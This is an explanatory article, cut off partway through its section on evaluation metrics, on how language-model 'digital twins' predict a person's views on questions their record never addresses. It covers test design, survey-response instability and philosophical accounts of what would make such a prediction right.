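# Extrapolating an individual's views to questions they never addressed

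## What does it mean to extrapolate a person's views?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues the text it receives. If that text describes a real person and ends with a question, the model can continue it with an answer written as that person. Researchers call a model built to reproduce one real person's answers a digital twin. A model tasked with answering or deciding for one person is that person's *representative*. The person is the *represented person*, and everything the model receives about them, such as interview transcripts, age and political party, is the *record*.

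*Extrapolation* means predicting a person's view on a question that the record does not answer. A model that represents someone will eventually be asked such a question, and it will usually answer as fluently as if it were quoting the record.

The problem comes up whenever someone wants to act on people's views without asking them each time. In policy consultations, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) proposes agents that represent the public's views in decisions about AI, and the thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests whether digital twins can recover citizens' preferences on proposals those citizens had not directly evaluated. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, want models to vote for small investors in mutual funds. Only 2% of these investors opted in to a Vanguard pilot that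 let them choose a voting policy. For group decisions, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to stand in for members of a small group looking for a statement they could all accept. *Habermolt* (2026) also delegates deliberation to AI representatives. In medicine, someone has to work out which treatment an unconscious patient would have chosen. Personal agents, the subject of *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), make decisions and send messages for their users across many tasks, so they routinely face questions their users haven't answered.

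Maya, an invented example, is a retired nurse who supports public health care, opposes most new taxes and distrusts large technology firms. Her town is deciding whether to allow driverless ambulances, which she has never discussed. Her support for public health care suggests she would favour them if they would reach patients sooner. Her distrust of technology firms suggests she would oppose them, as does her view of taxes if the town would need a new one to pay for the scheme. Her years as a nurse could count either way, since a driverless ambulance might free a second crew member to treat the patient, or she might see it as another machine replacing a colleague. A representative told to vote on Maya's behalf would have to weigh all of this and choose yes or no.

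### From a record to an answer

The usual method of building a "digital twin" of a person is fairly simple. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Participants also answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American opinion, and other questionnaires. The researchers then assembled five alternative records for each participant: a few demographic facts, a short self-description, the survey answers, the interview transcript, and the survey and interview together.

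The representative itself is a prompt. In the current revision of the study, the opening instruction tells Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the company Anthropic, that it is simulating a specific real respondent and should answer "exactly as this person would, based only on what you can infer about them". The record follows, in labelled blocks. Then come up to four survey questions with their answer options, and a form with a single response field per question, in which the model must repeat one of the options word for word or give a number within the allowed range. The form has no separate field for reporting that the record gives the model nothing to go on. (For 200 participants the researchers did also ask for a probability on each option, which recovers some of that information.)

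A person's record can also enter a model through fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of examples and so changes the model's parameters as well as its input. Fulay and colleagues compare prompting with fine-tuning for shareholder votes. With prompting, the same model serves every shareholder, and its votes for two shareholders differ only because it receives different text about them. Fine-tuning on people's preferences may improve predictions, but it may also make the model less general. For example, a model fine-tuned only on votes on environmental and social proposals might fail on other kinds of proposals.

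The fine-tuned models in the study by Park and colleagues learned from other participants' answers to the same questions that the models were then tested on. That is a sensible way to complete a survey, but it requires several hundred people to have already answered the question. No such answers exist for Maya's ambulance question unless the town runs a poll first.

A person's record can also be represented as numbers. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a network on General Social Survey data to represent each respondent as a list of 50 numbers. Training adjusts the list to fit the respondent's answers. The network combines this list with similar lists for the question's wording and the survey year, and returns the probability that the respondent agrees.

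One notation fits all of these designs. Let *i* be the represented person, *rᵢ* the record, *q* the question and *M* the model. The predicted answer, which carries a hat, is

*âᵢ*(*q*) = *M*(*rᵢ*, *q*)

and the person's own answer is *aᵢ*(*q*). With an empty record the formula gives *M*(∅, *q*), the *model default*, which is what the model answers when nobody has told it anything about the person. With the demographic facts *dᵢ* alone it gives *M*(*dᵢ*, *q*), the *demographic prediction*. The output can be a probability instead of a choice. Fulay and colleagues write it as the chance that shareholder *i* supports a given proposal, and a fund could then weight these chances by the size of each holding and add them up.

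On a multiple-choice question, a prediction is correct when *âᵢ*(*q*) equals *aᵢ*(*q*). For opinions in free text, exact equality is too much to ask, and Jarrett and colleagues propose to count a representative as equivalent to the person when both lead the group, on average, to outcomes of the same value to its members. (Whether agreement with the person's own answer is the right target at all is a separate dispute.)

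Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, use the same construction for chatbots that consult simulated individuals before answering a contentious question. They call the discrepancy between the simulations and the people they represent the fidelity gap, and their mathematical guarantees of proportional representation depend on its size. Their experiments do not measure this gap because they had no access to how the real people would value the responses. They could only test how well a small selection of simulations represented the whole pool. A system can do well on that test and still misrepresent Maya, because the test does not use *aᵢ*(*q*).

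### Interpolation and extrapolation

*Extrapolating to Unknown Opinions Using LLMs* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes interpolation from extrapolation by topic. Interpolation is predicting people's opinions on a topic similar to one they have already spoken about. Extrapolation is predicting their opinions on new topics, for instance their views on climate change from their trust in scientists. The paper studied groups, but the distinction also applies to individuals. If a person never addressed a question but did address a very similar one, their record all but answers it, and predicting their view is interpolation. It is extrapolation if the record contains nothing that close.

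The digital-twin prompt in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) is designed to interpolate. It gives the model up to seven messages a participant has already rated and tells it to rate a new message by its similarity to those.

It is harder to say how much extrapolation a survey test requires. The GSS asks whether sex before marriage is wrong, and it also asks the same thing about people in their early teens. If a tester removes only the question that the model has to predict, the person's answer to the other one stays in the record. Park and colleagues describe this version of the test and a stricter one, which removes the whole survey module containing the question. Only the stricter version requires much extrapolation, even though the person and the question are the same in both. The researchers also dropped 27 of the 177 GSS questions from their scoring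 because the interviewer had asked nearly the same thing, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year.

Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check the interview transcripts of 200 participants against the 150 remaining questions. On average, participants had stated their answer to 10.5% of the questions and had stated or implied it for 41.4%. For 67 of the questions, no participant had stated an answer. The share stated or implied was 70% for facts and behaviours, but only 26% for political attitudes and votes and 24% for social and moral attitudes. So on the subjects where a representative would most often have to vote or advise, a two-hour interview gave no clear basis for answering about three in four questions. These figures are less certain than they look, because they depend on a model's judgement of what one can infer "with reasonable confidence",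 and the same model produced the simulations.

The word "implied" also covers both near-certain inferences and much weaker ones. One participant had been on disability for about 17 years, so they almost certainly have no supervisor at work. Another called themselves very liberal or progressive in almost all situations, and the labelling model took this as a basis for their view of the death penalty. This second inference is weaker because it relies on how other people who describe themselves this way tend to see executions. Most oppose them, but the participant may be an exception. The less a person's record bears on a question, the more the model has to rely on what it has learned about people in general.

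An inference can still be wrong when the topics are closely related. Fulay and colleagues describe an investor who generally supports climate-focused proposals but makes exceptions for the industry in which they work. If the next proposal affected that industry, the investor's past votes would seem closely relevant but would lead to the wrong prediction. Similarly, suppose Maya had once spoken in favour of driverless buses. Predicting her view of driverless ambulances would then look like interpolation, but ambulances carry patients who may stop breathing on the way, and a nurse is especially likely to care about that difference.

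### Four kinds of silence

A record can lack an answer for different reasons, but the prompt is always *rᵢ* without the answer, followed by *q*. The reasons differ in facts about the person, and these facts determine whether anyone can ever check the prediction.

In the first kind of silence, the *hidden answer*, the person has answered *q*, but a tester removes the answer from the record before the model sees it. Researchers call *q* a held-out question. A common source is Twin-2K-500, a collection of survey answers from over two thousand people. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes 500 of its questions as input and another 88, spread over 17 prediction tasks, as held out. Because *aᵢ*(*q*) exists and is on file, the tester can score the prediction immediately. The standard accuracy figures for digital twins come from such tests. But outside a test nobody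 needs a representative to predict an answer already on file, so those figures indicate accuracy in actual use only as far as hidden answers resemble the other kinds of silence.

An *unasked view* is an opinion a person holds but has never been asked about. Maya may have made up her mind about driverless ambulances while reading the local paper. Nobody has recorded her opinion, but one phone call would provide an answer to check a prediction against. Everyday agents constantly have to deal with preferences their users haven't stated. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone for their user, separates what an agent can infer from the user's history (the usual restaurant) from what it has to ask (the time and the size of the party tonight). The seven agents tested had particular trouble with the details only the user could supply.

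People sometimes leave a view unstated because they want to keep it private. Kim and Lee suggest that prediction could let researchers study opinions on sensitive issues without asking about them directly. This may be harmless when researchers estimate a population average, but predicting the view of a named person who has declined to answer gets around their refusal, and the more accurate the prediction, the more completely it does so.

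An *unformed view* is harder to handle, because there may be no *aᵢ*(*q*) yet for the prediction to match. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with a user, includes preferences that users discover only during the interaction. Direct questions fail to elicit these; the agent has to show the user relevant information first. If Maya has never thought about driverless ambulances, her reply may depend on whether she first reads about response times or about the company that makes the vehicles. A tester can score a prediction against her reply, but asking her helped to create it, and she might have answered differently on another day, with another leaflet. Hidden answers are a poor guide to this case. Maya's town wants to know before the issue attracts public interest, but as Kim and Lee point out, questions tend to enter surveys only afterwards, when many respondents will have heard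 the arguments.

The last case is the *unreachable person*, someone who has died or can no longer understand the question. Such a person may never have formed a view, and often nobody can tell whether they did. Unless they left an answer somewhere outside the record, there is nothing to check the prediction against. Researchers can sometimes still check predictions about a group. The GSS has asked whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry only since 2008, and Kim and Lee used their network to estimate what Americans would have said in earlier years. Nobody can put the question to a respondent of 1975 as she was then. But for years in which the GSS had not asked a question, the researchers could compare their estimates with polls by other organisations, and agreement supports the estimated trend. It doesn't show that the network was right about any one respondent, since errors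 about individuals can cancel out in an average.

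## What would make an extrapolated view right?

If Maya's answer is on file, a tester can simply compare the prediction with it. Otherwise, someone must first decide what the prediction should match. There are at least three candidates, and the same predicted vote on the driverless ambulances can be right by one and wrong by another.

The simplest standard is the answer Maya would give if the town asked her today. Suppose she would say no because she mistakenly assumes that nobody will ride in the back with the patient. A representative that voted yes would still be wrong by this standard.

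One could instead ask what Maya would say once she had the relevant information and time to think. If she learned that each vehicle carries two paramedics and talked the scheme over with former colleagues, she might come to support it. The yes vote would then count as right, even though she would have objected to it this afternoon.

Alternatively, one could call a representative faithful if the town's decision is the same as it would have been had Maya voted in person, even if the representative votes differently than she would have. If the scheme passes by 900 votes, a yes and a no on her behalf are equally faithful in this sense.

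### Does Maya have an answer today?

Maya's answer today is a usable standard only if she would give much the same answer two days later, and many people wouldn't. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe an American survey that asked the same people the same questions in January and June 1980. On relations with Russia and the level of government services, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, even though the researchers had merged a seven-point scale into two sides and a middle. About 30% would have matched by chance.

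In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse suggested that such figures arise because many people have no attitude at all on the issue and choose among the options more or less at random, out of politeness to the interviewer. Researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*. In the most extreme version of his model, some people have fixed opinions and the rest in effect flip a coin. If Maya were one of the rest, a prediction of her answer could be right only by luck.

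Zaller and Feldman propose that most people carry reasons on both sides of an issue, which they call considerations, and that an answer is the average of whichever considerations come to mind. Recent events and earlier questions make some considerations more likely to come to mind. Their main evidence is a 1987 survey in which interviewers spoke to people twice, a month apart, and recorded what they were thinking about. One respondent, a teacher, wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher seems to have had an opinion in both interviews.

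The survey's totals show the same pattern. Among people who explained their answers right after giving them, those whose comments all pointed the same way across both interviews repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. People whose comments were evenly balanced did so 50% to 59% of the time, though these groups had at most 11 members. Conflicting comments within a single interview hardly predicted who would change their answer, so Maya might sound entirely sure on the phone and still answer differently next month.

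Earlier questions in a survey can greatly affect how people answer later ones. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. In another group, interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, and 73% were then willing to let communist reporters in.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found something similar with gambles. In experiments published from 1971 onwards, they offered people one bet with a high chance of a small prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Their explanation is that people give more weight to the size of the prize when they have to name a sum of money, so the method of asking partly produces the preference. They called such preferences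 *constructed*. If Maya's preferences are like this, asking her to vote on the ambulances and asking how much tax she would pay for them could produce conflicting answers, and neither would be more truly her view than the other.

Other researchers attribute much of the instability to the questions. Survey wording is vague, and a person with a fixed opinion may place it at 3 on a seven-point scale one month and at 5 the next. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged many questions on the same broad issue, such as government involvement in the economy, so that the errors in single questions would tend to cancel out. They concluded that measurement error in individual questions had made voters look incoherent and unstable. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* likewise found surprisingly stable preferences in panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s,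 including among politically unsophisticated respondents. There is a similar dispute about priming, in which news coverage, for example, seems to change people's answers by bringing an issue to mind. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan note in *Decomposing Public Opinion* that critics have argued that many priming effects are better understood as effects of new information.

This hasn't ended the dispute. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) found stable opinions mainly among people who know which positions go together ideologically and who agree with their own party. They estimated that on many issues only 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views, and concluded that most of the instability was in the opinions themselves. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) found that "issue publics", groups of people with firm opinions on one topic they care about, exist but are smaller than researchers had presumed.

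Measurement error surely explains part of the instability, but averaging answers to remove it gives a representative only limited help. An average over twenty questions about health care may show that Maya steadily supports public provision, but the representative has to answer a single question about ambulances, and her answer to that question may still vary. Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts the same pattern as the measurement-error account, a stable tendency with answers scattered around it. The two accounts differ on whether the scatter is error around a true opinion or part of the opinion. If it is error, a good representative could in principle report Maya's view more accurately than she did on the phone, but if it is part of the opinion, there is no single true answer for the representative to find.

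### Can "she would have said yes" be true?

Suppose the town never asks Maya, and her representative votes yes. Someone defending the vote says, "She would have said yes." This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. On both standard philosophical theories of counterfactuals, it may be that neither this claim nor its opposite, "She would have said no," is true.

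Robert Stalnaker, in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), proposed that such a claim is true if Maya says yes in the possible situation most like the actual one, except that the town asks her. David Lewis, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), allowed that several situations might tie for most similar. In one, the clerk phones just after Maya has read about ambulance response times, and she says yes. In another, the clerk phones an hour later, when she has moved on to an article about the manufacturer, and she says no. If neither situation is closer to what actually happened, Lewis's theory makes both "she would have said yes" and "she would have said no" false, and it is true only that she might have said either.

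Stalnaker later argued that even in such ties, "she would have said yes or she would have said no" is true, because one half is true however we break the tie. But if no fact about the world breaks it, neither half is definitely true. The defence of the vote therefore fails on both theories, because it is false on Lewis's and no fact makes it true on Stalnaker's.

"If the town had asked her" does not specify the minute of the call, the exact wording or everything Maya had read that morning, and different ways of fixing these details give different answers. Her brain may well have allowed only one answer once every detail was fixed, but that doesn't settle what she would have said when the details are left open.

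A probability is a better target here. "There was a 70% chance that she would say yes" can be true when neither "she would say yes" nor "she would say no" is. A probability also distinguishes a person at 51% from a person at 99%, while a single guess would be "yes" for both. But the figure depends on the range of occasions it covers, and someone must decide which days, wordings and leaflets belong in that range. If every interview opened with questions about technology firms, Maya's figure might be well below 70%.

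### What a 70% chance of yes implies

Suppose Maya has a chance *p* = 0.7 of saying yes on an occasion drawn at random from the agreed range. Suppose also that the occasions are independent, so she doesn't remember an earlier answer and repeat it. A representative that always predicts yes will be right 70% of the time. No other single guess does better, even with complete knowledge of Maya.

Now ask Maya the same question twice. She says yes both times with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and no both times with probability 0.3 × 0.3, so her test-retest agreement is

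*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

The representative therefore matches Maya's answers more often than her own earlier answers do. Her earlier answer is a poor predictor because 30% of the time it is one of her less typical noes, which the representative never copies because it always says yes. The highest score any model could reach is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The 58% retest agreement is a benchmark, the score one would get by asking Maya once and reusing her answer.

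With many respondents, how far the ceiling on predictive accuracy lies above retest agreement depends on why answers are unstable. Suppose that 75% of people repeat their answer to a yes-or-no question. On Converse's model, half of all respondents might have fixed opinions while the other half flip coins. The best possible predictor would then be right about everyone in the first half and about half of the rest, for an accuracy of 75%, the same as retest agreement. But suppose, in the spirit of Zaller and Feldman, that everyone is somewhat ambivalent and gives the answer they lean toward about 85% of the time. Retest agreement is again about 75%, but the best predictor is now right about 85% of the time. Retest agreement alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases. Answers in real retests also aren't independent, since people may remember what they said, which raises agreement,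 or change their minds for good reasons, which lowers it.

The representative could also report the 0.7 itself. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. Over many occasions, a report of 0.7 averages 0.21, while a confident yes averages 0.30. The difference matters more when a town adds up many predictions. If a thousand residents were all like Maya, their representatives' best guesses would add up to 1,000 votes in favour, but only about 700 of the residents would vote yes themselves. If the scheme needed a three-quarters majority, it would pass with the representatives voting but almost certainly fail with the residents voting. Adding up the probabilities instead gives the correct expected total of 700.

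### What would Maya say after reflection?

If Maya's answers vary because she considers too little at a time, it seems more thought should make them consistent. Suppose 70% of her considerations favour the ambulances. If she answers on the first one that comes to mind, she says yes 70% of the time. If she goes by the majority of three, that rises to 78%, and it approaches 100% as she weighs more considerations. On this view, her considered answer is the one she already tends to give, without the random variation.

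Zaller and Feldman tested something close to this. They asked half of their respondents to talk through the issue before answering, and expected these people's answers to be more stable over the month, but they were not. Among less politically aware respondents, talking first appeared to make answers less stable. On whether the government should guarantee jobs, the correlation between the two interviews was 0.45 for those who had talked first and 0.68 for those who had not. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because only the second group could say that they had no interest in the question, which screened out many people without firm views. But Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, in which people's reports of their attitudes became less reliable as predictors when they were asked to give reasons for them. The suggested explanation is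 that people focus on reasons that are easy to state and neglect their feelings. Maya might list costs and response times and overlook an unease that she learned from years of nursing.

More information is different from more thought, and deliberative polls try to provide both. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) describe how a representative sample of citizens answers questions, learns about the issue, discusses it in small groups and then answers again. The result is an estimate of what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the issue. They argue that no collective will exists independently of some procedure for finding it, and that such results should guide a public without binding it. One person's considered view depends on the procedure in much the same way. A briefing that opened with response times might leave Maya with a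 different considered answer from one that opened with job losses, even if both contained the same facts.

Several philosophers have tried to avoid choosing a briefing by imagining that the person knows everything relevant. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) identifies a person's good with what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. The informed version of the person advises the actual one, so a fully informed Maya, who would have no use for a leaflet about the scheme, would still want the real Maya to read it. Railton was writing about what is good for people, and a vote can express other concerns, such as fairness to the paramedics. A representative could still borrow the idea and vote as the informed Maya would want it to.

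David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could be informed in the way such theories need. He argued that the adviser must know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them properly. But some lives are what they are partly because the person living them has never known an alternative, and if the adviser lives through the options one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. Even if she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, it is unclear that she could keep them all in mind at once, or that any one way of reacting to them would be correct. Sobel also worried that such an adviser might see the actual person's limited life much as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and wish for it to end.

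Connie Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that a fully informed version of a person may lack the authority to speak for them. People judge from a point of view shaped by their character and experiences. Becoming fully informed would change that point of view, perhaps so deeply that the actual person would have no reason to accept the verdict. If Maya had lived as an engineer, a patient and the head of a technology firm as well as a nurse, her judgments might no longer speak for the actual Maya.

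One reply is that voting on ambulances requires far less than full information, since nobody has to compare whole lives. Maya needs to know who rides in the vehicle, how often the software fails, how much sooner patients reach hospital and what the scheme costs, and she can learn all of this in an evening without becoming a different person. This answers most of Sobel's objection. Rosati's is harder to answer, because even a modest briefing can change how a person sees a question. If the briefing presents everything in terms of expected lives saved, Maya may stop giving weight to a frightened patient's wish to have a person at the wheel.

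Rosati later proposed a further condition in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). What a person would want under idealised conditions counts only if, thinking under ordinary good conditions, they would care what they would want in that idealised state. This suggests asking Maya in advance whose evidence she would trust and how she would want to decide. She might welcome a briefing from paramedics and refuse one from the manufacturer. Her considered answer would then be the one she reaches by a process she accepts. Even so, a representative that votes by that answer may go against what she would say today. Whether it is entitled to do so is part of the old dispute over whether representatives should be delegates or trustees.

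### What would the group have decided?

Jarrett and colleagues compare the group's decisions rather than asking for Maya's exact answer. They argue that matching what a person would say is too strict a test, because wording and style may not affect what the group decides. It can also be too weak, because small mismatches may compound over several rounds of discussion.

Let π describe how the real participants respond, and let π̂ describe the same group with models in place of one or more of them. A decision procedure τ, such as a vote or a mediated discussion, turns these responses into an outcome ω, and *Q*(ω) lists how much the outcome is worth to each participant. The measure is

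*D*(π, π̂) = max *L*( E[*Q*(ω) | π, τ], E[*Q*(ω) | π̂, τ] )

where E is the average over repeated runs, *L* is a measure of the difference between the two lists, and the maximum runs over all the procedures and valuations under consideration. If *D* is zero, the models are equivalent to the people they replace. An exact copy of a person always passes. Jarrett and colleagues prove that when some features of what people say make no difference to the value of the outcomes, representatives who are not exact copies pass as well.

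How much this protects Maya depends on which procedures the maximum covers. If the only one is a majority vote and the other voters approve the scheme by 900 votes, a representative that reverses her vote still passes the test. If the set also includes a lottery, in which the town draws one ballot at random and follows it, every ballot has some chance of deciding the outcome. Reversing Maya's vote then makes a difference, although a small one in a large town.

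The criterion also conflicts with accuracy in the 70% case. A representative that always votes yes is as accurate as possible, but under the lottery it makes a yes somewhat more likely than Maya would have. To be equivalent, it would have to vote yes at random 70% of the time, and it would then match her actual answer only 58% of the time.

Jarrett and colleagues tried their approach on consensus-finding. Groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The data came from 1,662 discussions with 2,290 participants. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques, then tested the models on people and questions that had not appeared in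 training.

When models without fine-tuning wrote critiques in place of one person or the whole group, the revised statements were significantly worse for the people replaced. Fine-tuned models caused little or no loss. The single replacements are weak evidence because the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques, so one bad stand-in could do little harm. When another language model compared the revised statements with the originals, the smallest model without fine-tuning fell 13% short of the best possible score after replacing one critique and 30% short after replacing all of them.

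The task also required little extrapolation, because the models received each participant's own opinion on the question under discussion, along with their opinions and critiques on other questions. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but repeated an earlier warning that a severe one would drive the rich abroad. The larger fine-tuned model produced the same warning, while the smaller one wrote only that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances. The models were much worse at predicting the real critiques when the researchers replaced the material from other questions with demographic facts. Maya's record contains no opinion on the ambulances, so these results don't show how a model would perform in her case.

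A deeper problem with using outcomes as the standard is that calculating *D* requires knowing what each outcome is worth to Maya, which her record doesn't show. Jarrett and colleagues used another language model to estimate how strongly each participant would agree with the final statement, and they acknowledge that only the approval of the people represented could properly settle whether a representative is faithful. They intend their models for simulating discussions and do not recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions. For an unanswered question, the group standard therefore still depends on a judgement about what Maya thinks or would think.

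## How well do models predict answers withheld from them?

Nobody can check a prediction of Maya's view on the driverless ambulances until the town asks her, so researchers test models on questions people have already answered, withholding those answers from the model. The meaning of the resulting percentage depends on which answers they withheld and how they scored the predictions.

### Setting up a test

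Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each. The participants then answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire and played five short games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Researchers first choose which answers to hide, for example all of Maya's GSS answers, then look for anything in the record that reveals them. Park and colleagues compared every GSS question with every interview question, a total of 54,694 pairs. A language model flagged the pairs that covered the same information, and people checked the flags. The researchers then excluded 27 questions from the scoring. One was the participant's astrological sign, which could be worked out from the date of birth the interviewer had asked for. Including those 27 questions would have raised the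 score for predictions from the interviews from 69.4% to 72.4%.

The researchers compare the model's predictions with Maya's own answers. A score of 69.4% is hard to interpret by itself, so they finally check how well simpler methods do. Random guessing gets about 35% of the GSS answers right. Always choosing the most common answer in the sample gets 59.3% right without any information about the individual. As another comparison, people's own answers two weeks later matched their first answers 79.5% of the time.

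### Which answers to hide

The simplest design hides a person's answers to individual questions but leaves their answers to closely related ones in the record, as with the two GSS questions about sex before marriage. A high score shows that the model can fill the gaps in a mostly completed questionnaire. That is useful to a survey company with missing data, but Maya's town has no such questionnaire on automated vehicles.

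Hiding a whole topic removes these neighbouring answers. When Park and colleagues predict a personality trait such as extraversion from survey answers, they withhold every answer about that trait. Zhang and colleagues give the model only one opinion, for instance on gun control, and ask it about 20 other topics.

A tester can also split the record by date. In actual use the record always comes before the question, but a random split lets the model use what someone thought in 2016 to predict what they thought in 2012. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) avoided this with data from 5,775 users of Debate.org, a website where people voted for one side or the other in online debates. The oldest 80% of each user's stances formed the record, and models predicted the rest. The researchers also deleted any earlier stance whose wording was too similar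 to a hidden one. To measure similarity, a program turned each statement into a list of numbers and compared the lists. The cutoff was 0.8, where 1 is the highest possible similarity.

Such a cutoff is easy to apply to over 100,000 statements, but it is only a rough measure of similarity in wording and meaning. It might keep two differently worded statements about assisted dying, even though a person's view on one nearly determines their view on the other. Splitting by date also has a limit, because debates that come later in a user's history aren't necessarily new to the model. The last votes date from 2018, and the models came out years afterwards, so they could have learned from later writing on the same issues.

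The most demanding design predicts people's behaviour in separate studies, with different tasks and kinds of question. Twin-2K-500, a data set by Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), comes close to this. It holds answers from 2,058 Americans to 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) breaks these down into six groups: 14 on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences, 48 from behavioural-economics experiments and 40 from a pricing study. The 88 held-out questions appear to be the last two groups, which total 88, and so would be part of the 500. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) also counts them this way.

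A model tested on Twin-2K-500 has to use facts such as how anxious or patient someone is to predict how they will respond in an experiment on, for example, the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because one has already paid for it. Peng, Brucks and colleagues tested digital twins of people in this panel on 19 studies.

### Keeping score

The most direct score is exact-match accuracy, the share of predictions identical to the person's answer. It suits questions whose options have no natural order, such as a choice of religion. On a scale from 1 to 7, though, it treats predictions of 6 and 1 as equally wrong when the person answered 5.

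Kinzinger and Hartmann use a score that gives credit for near misses. It divides the average distance between predicted and actual answers by the range of the scale, and subtracts the result from 1:

accuracy = 1 − mean of |*âᵢ*(*q*) − *aᵢ*(*q*)| / (highest option − lowest option)

Some accuracy measures give partial credit for near misses. On a seven-point scale, predicting 6 for a person who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Even poor predictions can score high on this measure. If people's answers were spread evenly across the seven options, a model that always predicted 4 would score 0.71, although it would match only one person in seven exactly. A score of 75% on this measure can therefore be a weaker result than 65% exact matches.

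Both scores can also fail to show whether a model tells people apart. Suppose Maya answers 2 on a five-point scale and Tom answers 4. One model predicts 3 for both of them, while another predicts 3 for Maya and 5 for Tom. Every prediction is off by one point, so both models score 0.75 and neither has an exact match. But only the second model correctly predicts that Tom is more in favour than Maya.

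Correlation across people measures whether, on a given question, people with higher answers also have higher predictions. It is 1 for the predictions 3 and 5 and undefined for 3 and 3, because predictions that never vary carry no information about how people differ. However, correlation does not detect an error that is the same for everyone. The model that predicted 3 and 5 was one point too high for both people and still had a perfect correlation. A town that used such predictions to decide whether a majority supported a scheme could easily get the wrong result.

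Some studies instead calculate the correlation within each person, across several questions, which can give a very different result. For the five personality traits, Park and colleagues' interview-based predictions have a correlation of 0.83 within people but only 0.56 across people. The within-person correlation is higher partly because a model can do well on it by predicting what is typical of most people, for example that they tend to rate themselves as more conscientious than neurotic. The across-person correlation is more informative for a representative, because it depends on predicting how Maya differs from others.

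Many papers also divide accuracy by test-retest agreement, and call the result normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = accuracy / test-retest agreement

This normalisation assumes that a model can't be expected to match a person's answers more often than the person matches their own. Predictions from interviews and survey answers together score 0.92 on this scale, but always choosing the most common answer would score about 0.75 (59.3 divided by 79.5), so most of the 0.92 requires no knowledge of the person. Scores can also exceed 1, as the example of Maya's 70% chance of yes showed. Normalised scores also don't show how often a model is wrong. With the older model GPT-4o, predictions from interviews scored 0.83 but got about one answer in three wrong.

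### Do opinions on one topic predict opinions on another?

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts a group's answers. They selected poll respondents who shared one opinion, such as support for gun control, and recorded how the group's answers on another topic were distributed over the options. They then gave the same opinion to Llama-2 7B chat, a small model from 2023, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. A similarity of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

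When the model was given no opinion, its similarity to the groups ranged from 0.28 to 0.45. Giving it one opinion raised the similarity by 0.03 to 0.11 in nine of ten cases. In the tenth case, people with a negative opinion on climate change, it fell from 0.40 to 0.38, although the researchers claim that prompting brought the model closer to people "in all circumstances". The measurements are rough because they use the probabilities for the first piece of text in the model's reply. When the researchers checked 100 questions by hand, those probabilities agreed with the model's written answer on only 69.

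In a training experiment in the same paper, the researchers had the model write many responses on the known topic, kept those that best expressed the group's opinion, and trained the model on them, repeating this three times. Although they trained it only towards the known opinion, similarity on the other topics rose further in every case. After training towards support for gun control, for example, it was 0.52, compared with 0.37 from prompting and 0.33 with no opinion given. This suggests that the model had already learned from its original training data which opinions tend to go together.

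Predicting a group is much easier than predicting its members. If 60% of a group support a proposal, a model can match the group perfectly by assigning "yes" to a random 60% of its members and "no" to the rest. But it will be right about only 52% of members on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So Zhang and colleagues' results show that a person's record can be informative about an unrelated topic, but not how well Maya's record predicts her views.

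Malone and colleagues did test individuals. They gave nine models either no information about a user, demographic facts, the user's earlier stances, or both. Their score is the macro F1, which needs some explanation. For the answer "agree", precision is the share of the model's "agree" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real agreements that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

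F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

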